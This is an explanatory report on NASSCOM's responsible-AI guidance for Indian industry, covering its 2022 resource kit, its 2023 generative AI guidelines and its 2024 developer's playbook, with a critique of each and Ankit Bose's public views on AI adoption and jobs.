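# Ankit Bose and NASSCOM's responsible AI guidelines for Indian industry

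## Ankit Bose, NASSCOM and the Responsible AI Resource Kit

Ankit Bose is a technology executive who has headed the AI unit of the National Association of Software and Service Companies (NASSCOM), the trade association of India's technology industry. During his time in that post, NASSCOM published three sets of voluntary guidance on building and using AI: a Responsible AI Resource Kit in October 2022, guidelines for generative AI in June 2023, and a playbook for developers in November 2024. Bose matters here mostly as the head of the unit that ran NASSCOM's work on responsible AI. He spoke for that work in public, on behalf of an industry that employs close to six million people.

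Responsible AI here means building and using AI in ways that find and reduce harms such as bias, privacy breaches and unsafe outputs. Self-regulation means that companies, or an association they belong to, write rules for themselves and face no legal penalty for ignoring them. Generative AI produces text, images, audio, video or other content. The 2022 kit has little to do with generative AI. Most of the examples in its technical guide are systems that classify or predict, such as a bank's model for deciding who gets a loan. OpenAI released ChatGPT the month after the kit came out.

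### What NASSCOM can and cannot do

NASSCOM was founded in 1988. On its page *What We Do*, it values the sector it represents at $250 billion and lists policy advocacy among its main tasks, alongside market access, talent and innovation. Its president, Rajesh Nambiar, said in an interview with Investment Reports (*Rajesh Nambiar*, 2026) that its members include IT services firms, startups, engineering and product companies, and "global capability centres", the in-house technology offices that multinationals run in India. He said almost every technology-related company in the country belongs, though NASSCOM has only some 3,200 members. He also called it a bridge between industry and government that does not carry any single company's agenda.

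A trade association can advise its members and lobby the government, but its guidance isn't legally binding. In November 2022, a month after the kit's launch, NASSCOM and an affiliate, the Data Security Council of India, answered the telecom regulator's consultation on AI and big data with an 18-page submission, *NASSCOM & DSCI feedback to the Telecom Regulatory Authority of India (TRAI)* (2022). NASSCOM now wants the government's next budget to commit to an AI scheme for IT firms, initially for three years, according to Hindustan Times' *Nasscom seeks AI transformation scheme for IT firms in Budget 2027-28* (2026). In June 2026 it also held a consultation on AI governance with a project of the UN human rights office, as reported in New Kerala's *Nasscom Calls for Practical AI Governance Over High-Level Principles* (2026).

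### Bose's career and his time in the post

The fullest account of Bose's career is Foundry's *Ankit Bose*, a speaker profile for a September 2025 conference of chief information officers. It credits him with over 20 years of experience in engineering, consulting and strategy, across several continents and in government, utilities, telecoms, retail and manufacturing, but names no earlier employer. He has a bachelor's degree in computer science from Mumbai University and a postgraduate degree in AI and machine learning from the University of Texas at Austin. The profile also describes him as an advocate of "self-governance", meaning self-regulation. Part of the same text appears in NASSCOM's (2024) programme for its November 2024 responsible AI conference, where Bose gave the welcome remarks, so the biography probably comes from Bose or NASSCOM.

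Bose was NASSCOM's "Head of AI" by October 2022, when it listed him under that title among the speakers at the event where it unveiled the kit. He has the same title in the list of contributors to the kit's technical guide. He still held the job in February 2026, when he spoke to reporters at the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi, according to News Arena's *AI won't hurt Indian firms' business* (2026). He also has the title in *AI Transitioning Jobs, Not Eliminating Them*, a Deccan Chronicle interview from after the summit. It is unclear when he started or whether he has since left.

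So Bose did not inherit the kit from a predecessor who had launched it. It is harder to say how much of it is his own work, because the technical guide credits 30 people without specifying each person's contribution, and the contact person is Raj Shekhar, then NASSCOM's responsible AI lead.

### Who made the kit

NASSCOM launched the kit together with the Responsible AI Hub, its AI unit's programme for responsible AI, and the kit was the Hub's first big product. The page *Responsible AI Hub* lists two aims for the programme: to spread responsible AI practices at scale and to build the industry's capacity and commitment to follow them. According to the page, the Hub works with companies, universities, development agencies, and central and state governments.

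Gupta, in *Industry body Nasscom launches responsible AI hub and resource kit*, names five companies that helped make the kit: Fractal Analytics (an Indian analytics firm), Microsoft, Deloitte, Tata Consultancy Services and IBM Research. Of the 30 contributors to the technical guide, 23 came from these companies, including seven from Microsoft, and the other seven came from NASSCOM.

Two of the Fractal contributors told INDIAai, the national AI portal that also hosts the kit, that the hardest part was making the kit fit every industry. They wrote it from the point of view of practitioners because the analysts and developers who do the day-to-day work may not be diligent about responsible AI, even where their company's leadership wants to be. Sagar Shah, one of the two, also expected new laws abroad, including in the United States, to affect Indian developers. He wanted companies to anticipate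 them, which is sensible for an industry that sells so much of its work to foreign clients. Shah also claimed that India was "the first nation to think about practicing responsible AI", which is hard to reconcile with the technical guide's reference to a regulatory sandbox already running in Norway.

The launch event lasted three hours and drew more than 90 people in person and 440 online. Abhishek Singh, who ran the government's National e-Governance Division, launched the kit. According to OpenGov Asia, he thought India's biggest challenge was to align business interests with the principles of responsible AI, and that the government could use the kit in its own programmes. OpenGov Asia also quoted an unnamed NASSCOM representative, who said the kit would give the country a "common lingo" to serve as a benchmark. The kit is based on familiar principles: non-discrimination, safety, privacy,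 security, transparency, explainability, accountability, respect for human values, and compliance with the law.

### The governance framework: scoring risk

The kit has two main parts, for different people in a company. The governance framework is for management. *Responsible AI Policy*, from CeRAI, the responsible AI centre at the Indian Institute of Technology Madras, describes it as a way for companies to identify and assess risks as they develop, deploy and monitor AI. The framework's main component is a scoring exercise, NASSCOM's *Risk Identification and Assessment Tool*.

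A company starts with a library of 43 risks in 11 categories, from strategy and data to suppliers and society, and picks out those that apply to the system it wants to build. It then scores each risk from 1 to 5 for likelihood and for impact. The impact score is the highest score the risk gets on any of seven measures. The company multiplies likelihood by impact to get the risk score. A score of 15 or more is high, 10 to 14 is medium, and below 10 is low. The company plots the results on a red, yellow and green heat map, which management uses to decide whether to continue the system, stop it or watch it closely.

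The thresholds have a consequence that is easy to miss. This is how a risk with the worst possible impact, a 5, comes out at each level of likelihood:

| Chance that it happens | Likelihood score | Risk score | Category |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1–20% | 1 | 5 | Low |
| 21–40% | 2 | 10 | Medium |
| 41–60% | 3 | 15 | High |
| 61–80% | 4 | 20 | High |
| 81–99% | 5 | 25 | High |

A disaster with a one-in-five chance therefore lands in the green zone, which NASSCOM says should get the lowest priority. Companies also score how fast a risk would strike and how poorly prepared they are for it, but these scores affect only the size of the risk's bubble on the map, not its category. NASSCOM presents the thresholds as an illustration for a company with "a certain risk appetite", so companies could set stricter or looser ones depending on how cautious they are.

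The seven impact measures are a bigger problem because nearly all of them track damage to the company. They are revenue, gross margin, recurring contract revenue, growth, regulatory trouble, brand, and information security. Only information security covers customers directly, through the protection of their data. The library does include the risk that an opaque model unfairly shuts some people out of a service, but a lender using this scheme would score that risk by its possible effect on the lender's own sales, fines or reputation. The score could be low if the people shut out are poor and unlikely to complain.

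### The architect's guide: from data to use

The other main part, NASSCOM's *Responsible AI Architect's Guide*, starts from harm to users and to society, which makes up for some of this. It is for the people who design and build systems, and it follows a project through seven stages: impact assessment, data collection, prototyping, testing, building for production, deployment and monitoring. In several places, the guide uses a bank's loan model as an example, which shows how the stages fit together.

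Before anyone builds the model, the team writes down whom it could hurt and how. For a loan model, the obvious danger is wrongly denying people money or opportunities, which the guide calls an allocation harm. According to the guide, this assessment may lead a company to postpone a system or withhold some of its features. The team then checks whether the past applicants in its data represent the people who will apply in future, and whether a harmless-looking field reveals something sensitive. A postal code, for instance, can indicate membership of an underrepresented community. At the prototype stage, data scientists, lawyers and social scientists agree on what to measure, and they put those measures on a dashboard that flags when the model breaks a rule.

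Testing covers whether the model does its job, treats minority groups fairly and withstands deliberate attacks. The guide is fairly clear here about who does what. Data engineers check the quality of the data, record where it came from and verify that people consented to its collection. Data scientists run the tests together with representatives of the end users. Project or product managers make sure that a test plan exists and includes tests for responsible AI.

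The guide's practical instruction for teams that do not know where to begin is to rerun their existing tests on minority applicants only. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that a bank tests its model on 10,000 past applications, 1,000 of them from a minority group, and finds it right 90% of the time. When the team reruns the test on those 1,000 alone, the model is right only 72% of the time. The overall figure hid the problem because the model was right on 92% of the other 9,000. According to the guide, a substantial gap like this could mean that the training data was biased or not diverse enough, though it gives no figure for "substantial".

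This check takes almost no extra work because the team has already written the tests, but it does not catch everything. If loan officers used to turn down good minority applicants, and the test data labels those refusals as correct, a model that reproduces those decisions will look accurate for every group. To detect this, the bank needs to compare how often each group gets a loan. "Disparate impact", another measure in the guide, is roughly this comparison. The bank can also change one detail of an application and see whether the decision changes.

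A company that follows the guide writes a datasheet describing how it collected its data and what the data's limits are, a model card describing the model's abilities and intended uses, and a factsheet covering the finished service. Before launch, the team works through a ten-item checklist. Most items are ordinary engineering checks, such as whether the system is fast enough and can handle the load, but the list also includes bias testing and a channel for complaints. After launch, the team keeps monitoring the model, because the people who apply for loans change over time and a model that was fair at the start can become unfair. The company may do this checking itself or let a regulator or outside auditor do it.

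A system's explanations should also differ by reader. The data scientist wants to know how the model works overall, while the loan officer needs the reasons for a single decision. The applicant wants to know what to change, for example that a higher income would have led to approval.

Much of this advice was standard in 2022, and much of it came from the partners. The guide recommends Microsoft's guidelines for designing how people interact with AI, and IBM's toolkits for fairness, explainability and security. Many of these tools are free and open source, so the advice is useful even to a small firm. But the case studies come from Microsoft, IBM and Fractal, and IBM's reads like an advertisement for its Watson product.

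Fractal's case study is the most revealing because it shows a company regulating itself. During the COVID pandemic, Fractal worked with a drone maker on a system that spotted people standing too close together and alerted the authorities. Fractal blurred everyone in the footage, encrypted their identities and logged each time an official looked one up. These safeguards were real, but Fractal also judged for itself whether the project should go ahead. It concluded that the project benefited society and passed the "newspaper test" (roughly, whether a company would be comfortable reading about its conduct in the press). The case study mentions no outside review of that judgment.

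Gupta reported that NASSCOM planned to update the kit as research and practice developed. Fractal's contributors hoped that thousands of Indian companies would adopt it within months. The clearest evidence of later use is in NASSCOM's own work. Its *GenAI Guidelines* (2023) link to both the governance framework and the architect's guide. NASSCOM also drew on the kit and the new guidelines for nine questions that businesses answered about their own practices in *The State of Responsible AI India 2023*, a survey it ran that October and November.

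## The 2023 generative AI guidelines and the 2024 Developer's Playbook

In June 2023, NASSCOM followed the 2022 kit with guidelines for generative AI (the 2023 Guidelines), which set out duties. MediaNama's *NASSCOM issues guidelines on research, development and use of Generative AI* (2023) gives the release date as 5 June, while a summary by the law firm Fox Mandal, *NASSCOM Unveils Guidelines For Generative AI*, gives it as 6 June. In November 2024, NASSCOM released the Developer's Playbook for Responsible AI in India (the Playbook), a long checklist for people who build AI systems.

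According to a NASSCOM policy newsletter (2023), a meeting at its head office on 17 May, less than three weeks before the 2023 Guidelines were released, brought together more than thirty industry leaders to discuss a draft, along with labour codes and hybrid work. Frontline reported that NASSCOM also consulted academics and civil society. Law.asia's *Nasscom releases guidelines to define AI frameworks* quotes the aim as a "robust, common understanding of normative obligations", meaning that NASSCOM wanted the industry to agree on who ought to do what.

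### Harms and duties in the 2023 Guidelines

The harms on NASSCOM's list include misinformation, intellectual property infringement, privacy violations, the spread of bias, large-scale disruption of lives and livelihoods, environmental damage and cyberattacks, according to IT Voice's *Nasscom releases guidelines for responsible AI aimed at researchers, developers and users*. Fox Mandal adds plagiarism in academic work. These were common worries in the months after ChatGPT came out. The guidelines link to a Forbes article on students using ChatGPT for homework, a Wired article on Italy's ban on the chatbot, research by the security firm Check Point on criminals who had started using it, and the March 2023 open letter calling for a pause in "giant AI experiments".

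The duties depend on a person's role. Generative AI researchers should follow privacy norms and tell the public about a project's values, goals, motivations, methods, training data and tools. Business Standard's editorial *Regulating AI* also mentions audits of how researchers collect and use data, checks for harmful bias, and safety tests in regulated environments. NASSCOM wants researchers to publish their findings openly where they can, so that outsiders can help investigate the risks.

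Developers have the most responsibilities. They should assess risks and maintain internal oversight throughout a system's life. They should follow data protection and intellectual property rules when they gather training data, and consider the effects on people and the environment. Where an output has high stakes, as in consumer lending, they should build in a technical way to explain it. They should also give people a way to complain and seek redress when a system causes problems.

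Users have fewer obligations. They should follow a product's terms of service and safety rules, respect other people's rights, and not use the product to spread disinformation.

NASSCOM asks all three groups to show reasonable caution, foresight, transparency and accountability, according to Communications Today's *Nasscom releases guidelines for responsible AI use*. It applies this to organisations of every size and location. A student using a chatbot and a company training a large model therefore have the same general duties, though these must require different things of them in practice.

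The most demanding item is public disclosure. Developers should disclose the sources of their data and algorithms, along with other technical details about how they built the system, what it can do and where it falls short. There are two exceptions. One is for proprietary information, since Fox Mandal describes the technical details that developers should publish as "non-proprietary". The other is for public safety. According to IT Voice, developers can withhold their data sources and algorithms if they can demonstrate that disclosure would endanger the public. Because the guidelines are voluntary, in practice the developer would decide whether it had met that test. The exception for proprietary information probably matters more, because a company can treat much of what it knows about its own model as a trade secret.

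### Reception

Frontline pointed out that the 2023 Guidelines are not an operating manual. A developer asked to assess risks throughout a system's life still has to work out which risks to assess, how to assess them, and when to stop. MediaNama wondered how, "if at all", anyone would implement the guidelines.

Anivar Aravind, a public interest technologist in Bengaluru, gave Frontline a more specific criticism. He welcomed the industry's decision to write its own principles, but thought the rollout of AI systems needed more attention because India has limited data sets and a higher potential for bias. His concern is sound, because a developer can fully disclose its data sources and still sell a model that works badly for people the data barely covers, and the harm begins when someone uses it.

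In an editorial, Business Standard expected the guidelines to need constant updating, starting with the definition of generative AI. NASSCOM planned further editions and promised specific guidance for different use cases. Seventeen months later, however, the Playbook's reference list still cited the June 2023 edition.

Bose was already NASSCOM's head of AI when the 2023 Guidelines came out, but other people presented them. Debjani Ghosh, then NASSCOM's president, called them a first-of-its-kind initiative. Anant Maheshwari, who chaired NASSCOM and was president of Microsoft India, said that good governance would help the industry realise AI's potential. Ashish Aggarwal, the head of public policy, explained the thinking behind them to Sourabh Lele of Business Standard and described them as the first industry-led attempt at common standards. Bose may well have contributed to the Guidelines,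 given his job, but there is no evidence of it in these accounts.

### Who made the Playbook

*The Developer's Playbook for Responsible AI in India* (NASSCOM, 2024) credits Bose as one of four people who gave "direction and oversight". The others were Sangeeta Gupta, NASSCOM's chief strategy officer, and Pravin Anand and Ajai Garg, lawyers from the firm Anand and Anand. Raj Shekhar of NASSCOM and Vibhav Mithal, an associate partner at the firm, led the research and drafting, with support from two junior colleagues. Nearly 60 other people gave feedback, including staff from Microsoft, Infosys, Amazon's cloud business and the Centre for Internet and Society, a research group. Bose helped supervise the Playbook but was not its author, and it is unclear how closely he worked on the text.

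NASSCOM launched the Playbook on 21 November 2024 at its responsible AI conference in New Delhi and announced it to the press eight days later. The only remark attributed to Bose in the press release is that the Playbook builds on the existing work of the Responsible AI Hub (NASSCOM, 2024). He also moderated a conference panel on whether investors should make responsible AI a condition of funding startups (conference programme, NASSCOM, 2024). Such a condition would put some pressure on startups to follow voluntary guidance, but Bose's role as moderator doesn't show that he supports it.

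The launch took ten minutes. Speakers from two companies, NeuroPixel.ai and United We Care, then had 40 minutes to show how their teams were applying the Playbook's measures. The Playbook credits both speakers with feedback on the draft, so the session was not an independent test.

### How the Playbook works

The Playbook consists of three guides, and a developer picks one according to what it is building. The first covers discriminative models, which classify or predict. There is another for generative models and a third for applications, meaning software that runs on either kind of model. Each guide follows a project through the same four stages and lists risks under each stage. Under each risk come the "risk mitigation prompts", which are instructions to check, do or document something. (They have nothing to do with the prompts that people type into a chatbot.) These are the 14 risks in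 the guide for discriminative models:

| Stage | Risks |
| --- | --- |
| Conception | Model unfit for its purpose; unaccountable development and use |
| Collection, processing and use of data | Violation of privacy rules; biased, dangerous or illegal outputs; unauthorised use of data; data breach |
| Design, development and testing | Misuse of another company's model; misuse of third-party or AI-written code; weak security and robustness; lack of transparency; unexplainable outputs; uninterpretable model |
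| Deployment, monitoring and maintenance | Uncontrolled deployment; unintended or malicious use by third parties |

The other two guides repeat most of this and add some recommendations. Developers of generative models should make reasonable efforts to label outputs as AI-generated and agree internally on which uses to prohibit. Developers of applications should make sure users know they are dealing with a machine.

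The guide for generative models leaves out the two risks about explaining outputs and interpreting the model, and gives no reason. This is odd, because NASSCOM had asked for explanations of high-stakes generative outputs only the year before. NASSCOM may have seen this as a matter for applications, since the need for an explanation depends on what people use a model for. The guide for applications does include both risks.

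Unlike the 2022 kit, the Playbook has no scoring. A company that wants to rank its risks, or decide which ones justify stopping a project, has to use the kit's risk assessment tool.

### An invented example: a lender's credit-scoring model

Suppose a lender wants a model to predict which applicants for small loans will repay. The lender and all the numbers here are invented, but the steps follow the guide for discriminative models.

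At the conception stage, the lender writes down what the model is for, where it will operate, and who could gain or lose from it. The lender also decides which errors to measure. The two obvious ones are lending to someone who defaults and refusing someone who would have repaid.

Next comes the data. The lender has 50,000 repayment records from past customers, who agreed to let it use their data to manage their loans. NASSCOM's prompts lead it through three questions under the Digital Personal Data Protection Act, 2023 (DPDP Act):

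1. Is the data "publicly available"? It is if the customers published it themselves, or if someone had a legal duty to publish it. The DPDP Act then does not apply, though the lender should still record the source. Repayment records fail this test.
2. Does training the model count as a "legitimate use"? If so, the lender needs no consent, but should document the data for reviewers.
3. If neither applies, does the lender have consent for this purpose? Training a credit-scoring model is a different purpose from managing a loan, so it has to ask again.

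The request for consent should describe the data and explain why and how the lender will use it. It should also tell customers how to withdraw their consent and how to complain, including to the data protection board. If only 30,000 of the 50,000 customers agree, the lender can lawfully train its model on their data, but they may differ from the customers who didn't agree. Under another prompt, the lender should use data that represents the people the model will affect. NASSCOM does not discuss what to do when these two instructions conflict.

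In testing, the lender should try the model under different scenarios to look for unfair treatment of particular groups. It takes 1,000 borrowers from towns and 1,000 from villages, all of whom repaid their loans and whose records it kept out of the training data. The model would have wrongly refused 80 of the town borrowers (8%) and 210 of the villagers (21%), which is the kind of bias Aravind was worried about. The lender should document this result for its own risk assessors or outside auditors. But the prompt, like the 2022 kit, contains no threshold for an unacceptable gap, so the lender has to set one itself. NASSCOM includes the telecom department's 2023 standard for rating the fairness of AI systems in the Playbook's reference list, but not in the guidance for this prompt.

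The lender must also decide whether the model has to be explainable. NASSCOM tells it to consider the law and what users expect, and says that the need is greatest where fundamental rights, life or safety are at stake. A small loan does not clearly involve any of these, so a reluctant lender could probably justify not making its model explainable. If the lender does provide explanations, it should fit them to the reader, as the 2022 kit also advised. The Playbook has a separate check for interpretability, which serves risk assessors and auditors, who need to understand the model itself. NASSCOM also calls for a human fallback, especially where the risk is high.

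Before launch, the lender should consult experts on any standards its sectoral regulator has set. For a bank, that regulator is the Reserve Bank of India, whose rules have developed since the Playbook came out. Its *Guidance on Regulatory Principles for Model Risk Management, 2026* (2026) counts even a spreadsheet as a model if a lender uses it to derive loan rates, so a credit-scoring system would qualify. The Playbook's open wording is a strength because the prompt still directs developers to the regulator's current standards after the rules have changed.

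The lender then releases the model in phases, beginning with, say, 500 applications at two branches. It keeps monitoring the model after that, and it needs a complaints procedure with staff to run it. This stage partly addresses Aravind's criticism because it deals directly with the rollout.

The lender may need to roll back the model if it starts to go wrong, so the prompts call for assessing in advance whether it can. Here that means keeping the old scoring method in working order. The recovery plan should limit harm to the people affected and the company. No prompt specifically covers reconsidering applicants whom the faulty model has already refused, and rolling back the model does not help them.

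### Where the Playbook gives way

NASSCOM says developers should not read any prompt "in an absolute or rigid manner", since the Playbook is meant for every sector and use, and the right precautions vary with the commercial context. Its examples are the developer of an open-source model, who may be unable to monitor what others do with it after release, and the developer of a general-purpose model, who cannot foresee every place and language in which people will use it. Both examples are fair, but the same flexibility applies to the credit-scoring model, where the lender controls everything and knows exactly whom the model affects. The Playbook is also not the guidance for specific use cases that NASSCOM promised in 2023.

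NASSCOM's guidance is weakest on erasure. When a borrower withdraws consent, the lender should stop processing her data and erase it, unless a law requires otherwise. Removing the data's influence from a model already trained on it is much harder than deleting a row from a database, and may require retraining the model. If erasing or correcting data is "technically infeasible", NASSCOM tells the developer to register the constraint for internal risk assessment or an external audit. That record is useful to an auditor, but it doesn't erase the borrower's data, and NASSCOM cites no provision of the DPDP Act that excuses a company on these grounds.

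Many other prompts end with advice to consult experts inside or outside the company. The guide for discriminative models alone does this more than a dozen times. Sometimes the advice is unavoidable. NASSCOM notes, for instance, that the DPDP Act does not define "publicly available", so a developer needs a lawyer's opinion. But the advice is harder to follow for small firms, which most need a free checklist. A large bank has lawyers on staff, while a startup with five employees has to pay for each opinion or guess.

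NASSCOM also declines to assign responsibility, saying that the Playbook is not an "accountability framework" because safe AI depends on several parties who control different parts of the process. This is true, but it leaves a gap in a very common situation. Suppose the lender buys its credit-scoring model from a vendor, and the model refuses too many villagers. The vendor chose the training data, and the lender chose where to use the model. NASSCOM tells them to settle their roles through operating procedures, contracts and licences, so the outcome will depend on which of them had more bargaining power, and the applicant is not a party to the contract.

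The same problem exists inside a company. NASSCOM defines a developer as an individual who does any of several jobs, from handling data to monitoring a finished model. A data scientist can run a bias test, but usually can't set up a complaints team or renegotiate a supplier's contract. Those steps need a manager's agreement, which the Playbook doesn't oblige managers to give. Amlan Mohanty, a lawyer at IIT Madras's responsible AI centre, cites the Playbook as an industry handbook, which is about right because it can help a company that already wants to do this work.

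## Bose on AI adoption, jobs and risk

The Playbook is a guide for developers on building AI carefully, while Bose's own public remarks are mostly about why India should adopt AI and why its technology industry has little to fear from it. He made the main ones in early 2026. According to Rediff's *AI provides huge opportunities to Indian firms; won't hurt business* (2026), he spoke to the news agency PTI on 17 February at the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi. Three days later he moderated a summit session on "sovereign AI", meaning AI that India controls itself, and told the audience that he leads all of NASSCOM's work in AI. He gave a longer interview after the summit. NASSCOM's (2026) programme for a Bengaluru conference on 24 September still lists him as head of AI.

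### Why he expects Indian firms to grow

In a PTI report carried by Deccan Herald, Bose asked, "AI is getting developed across the world, but who will deploy that", and answered that deployment takes people and India has them. A bank that buys an AI model, for example, still needs someone to connect it to its records, fit it to its procedures and check the results. Indian IT firms already do this kind of work for clients around the world. Bose therefore saw no major worry for them and said they would grow, with perhaps some short-term turbulence.

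In Deccan Chronicle's *Returns On AI Investments Will Begin To Emerge Steadily As Adoption Deepens*, Bose described AI's effect on work as "job transformation rather than job displacement". He expected AI to automate repetitive tasks in IT services and outsourced office work, and to help people with the rest. Because India's workforce is large and can be retrained, he expected "short-term friction" and then a significant opportunity.

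The weak point in Bose's argument is the step from more deployment to more jobs, because AI also reduces the labour each project needs. In a hypothetical firm where 70 people can now do a project that used to take 100, the firm would need about 43% more projects to keep everyone employed. Bose himself says code generation is increasingly AI-assisted, but he does not estimate how fast demand for projects will grow.

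More specifically, NASSCOM expects the demand to come from modernising old software, preparing data, cybersecurity and managing AI agents, according to IANS's *AI to Boost India's IT Sector, Says Nasscom* (2026). Its chairman, Srikanth Velamakanni, who also runs Fractal, said in September that Indian companies would have five to ten years of AI implementation ahead of them even if innovation stopped at once, as reported in Business Today's *India Inc has 5–10 years of AI implementation runway* (2026). His estimate may well be right, but it doesn't cover how many people the work will take.

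NITI Aayog, a government think tank, published *Roadmap for Job Creation in the AI Economy* (2025) with NASSCOM as a partner. The roadmap concluded that India's technology sector could lose 1.5 million jobs or create up to 4 million by 2031, depending on choices made now. Bose's forecast corresponds to the better of these outcomes. In the roadmap's foreword, Debjani Ghosh, who had presented the 2023 Guidelines as NASSCOM's president, thanked NASSCOM for its help.

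### Retraining and the supply of engineers

Bose told PTI that 150,000 people would be trained as AI developers "in the next few months". *India's AI Future Sovereign Infrastructure and Innovation at Scale* (2026), Digital Watch's summary of the session he moderated, gives the period as six months. By his count, nearly six million people in India work in software development, so the programme would reach about 2.5% of them. He also said NASSCOM was working with the government on college curricula, and he wants engineering courses to be more applied.

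His other figures concern AI engineers. He cited a 2024 study that put demand at about 600,000 and supply at about 450,000, and estimated that supply had since grown by 50–70%. That would make it 675,000 to 765,000, more than enough to meet the 2024 demand. But demand has probably grown too. In a report on AI skills, Deloitte and NASSCOM expected it to rise from 600,000–650,000 in 2022 to more than 1.25 million in 2027, or about 15% a year. At that rate India would need more than a million AI workers in 2026, and the shortage would be larger than the one Bose described. (The two sources may define an AI worker differently.)

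Training totals are also hard to interpret. In February 2026, NASSCOM's *India's tech industry continues to redefine AI-led transformation, efficiency and skilling* (2026) counted more than two million professionals trained in AI, including 200,000 to 300,000 with advanced skills. In June, NASSCOM put the advanced group at 100,000 to 200,000. In a July study, NASSCOM classed nearly 70% of early-career technology workers as proficient in AI but also warned of a workforce that relies on AI without strong engineering fundamentals, according to IANS's *India Set to Lead Global AI-Native Talent Hub* (2026).

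Bose is more cautious about AI adoption outside the technology sector. NASSCOM started an initiative for other industries in 2024 and reached about 500 senior executives in 11 or 12 cities. He described this as building awareness and said deep adoption still depends on finding the right uses for each sector.

### Smaller models for India

Bose doesn't want India to copy the largest models built in the United States and China, partly because India has too little computing power. He said the country had around 30,000 GPUs, the chips that train and run AI models, while some single companies operate more than 300,000. Sunil Gupta, who runs the data centre company Yotta, said at the session Bose moderated that the government's shared pool had about 38,000 GPUs, with another 20,000 on the way. Even that total would be less than a fifth of what Bose says some single companies operate. The shortage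 affects startups too, since founders of generative AI companies told NASSCOM that infrastructure costs had overtaken talent as their main obstacle to growth.

Bose argues that India should instead build smaller models trained on its own languages and cultural contexts, and use them in agriculture, education and healthcare. The goal is to improve citizens' lives rather than compete with the US or China. The Office of the Principal Scientific Adviser to the Indian government also favours small models in a white paper, because they can be accurate on local tasks while using less data and energy. It adds that large models could serve as a layer underneath the small ones, so India might still need access to a large model.

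This is a sensible plan for public services, but it doesn't protect the export business. A small model that advises farmers in Marathi is of little use to an IT firm whose American client wants a frontier model installed. ISAS (2026), a South Asia research institute in Singapore, warned that models like China's DeepSeek could begin to displace low-cost services and erode India's longstanding advantage in IT. Bose has to rely on the deployment argument to answer that warning.

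Bose sounds more ambitious when he talks about startups. Since October 2023, NASSCOM has run the GenAI Foundry, a support programme for generative AI startups. It selected 39 companies for the third cohort, or 37 according to the headline of its press release (NASSCOM, 2025). In the release, Bose said India was no longer building "mere copilots" but "autonomous systems that decide, act, and scale". The first two cohorts had raised a total of $15 million, which is very little compared with the cost of a frontier model. NASSCOM also reported that the first cohort's business had nearly doubled in a year while its headcount rose by half. Bose hopes for this pattern, in which work grows faster than AI saves labour, but NASSCOM picked these startups for their promise, so their results are weak evidence about firms with hundreds of thousands of employees.

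### The risks he names

Bose told Deccan Chronicle that companies were putting more emphasis on a "trust layer", because trust, safety and reliability become critical once they use AI at scale. He did not say what the layer consists of. The Playbook's instructions to developers probably come closest to a detailed description.

Bose also argued at a generative AI summit that companies should adopt responsible AI from the outset rather than add it later, according to Inc42's *Tech Experts Bat For Stronger AI Guardrails In The Era Of Deepfakes*. The Playbook's weak advice on erasing data from a trained model shows why it is better to start early.

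Bose said that many Indian languages still lack good annotated data at the scale India needs, and that government, universities and companies are building it from scratch. He presents this mainly as an obstacle to scaling AI, but the shortage is also a source of the bias that Aravind warned about in 2023.

Bose called data centres "power hungry" and said the key question was where the power comes from. He pointed to India's growing solar capacity and to better cooling and power usage effectiveness, the ratio of a data centre's total power use to the power its computers use. A lower ratio reduces waste, but total consumption can still rise if India builds many more data centres, as Bose wants it to.

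Bose is not known to have spoken publicly about catastrophic risk or about people losing control of AI systems. His interviewer at Deccan Chronicle did not ask about either, so his silence there is not evidence of his views. The closest he came was in comparing the international AI summits. He said the first, at Bletchley in Britain, focused on risks and harm, the one in France focused on action, and the conversation had since "matured toward impact". He evidently welcomed this shift, but that doesn't mean he dismissed the earlier focus on risks.

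### Jobs in late 2026

Employment did not collapse in the months after Bose's forecast. NASSCOM's February review put the whole technology industry's headcount growth at 2.3% for the financial year to March 2026, and its revenue growth at 6.1%, to $315 billion. India's five largest IT services firms added 16,055 employees between April and September 2026, up from 3,097 in the same months of 2025, according to Business Standard's *IT companies add 16,055 employees in H1FY27, but demand remains weak* (2026).

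The comparison overstates the improvement in 2026, however, because Tata Consultancy Services (TCS), the largest of the five, decided in 2025 to lay off nearly 20,000 people, which lowered the earlier figure. Graduates also tend to join in the second half of the calendar year. Gaurav Vasu of the research firm UnearthInsight estimated that 60–65% of the net additions were new graduates, and he did not see a revival.

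The Malayalam-language newspaper Mathrubhumi (2026) reported in October that the staffing firm Xpheno had found a 3% fall in headcount. Xpheno looked at IT and engineering staff, which may explain part of the difference. The five large firms' own counts are probably the better guide to their total headcount.

But totals can hide what happens to individual workers. Neeti Sharma, head of the staffing firm TeamLease Digital, told Business Standard that companies were laying off more people than they were replacing, especially those with five to 12 years of experience in software maintenance, manual testing and technical support. She said AI is reducing the need for routine work in these jobs. Hiring for AI, cloud, cybersecurity and specialised engineering was growing at about 16% a year, while IT hiring overall had fallen by 3%. The people losing their jobs may not have the skills for the new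 ones.

If a firm lays off a tester with ten years' experience and hires a graduate to work on AI, its headcount stays the same. Bose could call that job transformation, but the tester has still been displaced. So far he has been right that the industry would not cut jobs on a massive scale, but he has been too reassuring about mid-career workers in routine roles. It is too early to say whether the friction will be short-term.

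### Revenue and the dot-com comparison

His prediction that the companies would grow has held up only weakly. Growth in the July–September quarter stayed in the low single digits at most large firms, according to Business Standard's *BFSI demand, AI revenue help Indian IT firms weather Q2 growth slowdown* (2026). TCS's AI revenue, however, reached $3.1 billion, more than 10% of its total, and HCLTech's revenue from advanced AI rose by 78% to $219 million. AI also helped firms maintain their profit margins, which Dhruvaraj (2026), in *India's IT firms hold margins as AI gains offset cost pressures*, put at 24% for TCS and 21% for Infosys.

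The firms' older business is struggling. BNP Paribas analysed the results of 15 firms and found that clients were demanding a share of the savings from AI, which pushed down prices and shrank existing contracts. It expected revenue excluding acquisitions to fall below the previous year's, and the companies now expect a recovery only in the financial year that starts in April 2027, according to Prokerala's *IT Q2 results beat low expectations, but demand recovery pushed to FY28* (2026). Velamakanni had already made restoring IT firms' revenue growth a priority when he became NASSCOM's chairman in April 2026, according to Rediff's *Nasscom To Focus On AI Integration And Revenue Growth* (2026).

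Bose also predicted that AI investment would not end in a bust like the one that followed the dot-com boom, because data centres and GPUs need heavy spending at the start and pay off over several years. This isn't very convincing, because slow returns can also cause a bust if investors can't afford to wait. Telecom companies laid huge amounts of fibre-optic cable in the late 1990s, and much of it eventually proved useful, but many of the companies went bankrupt first.

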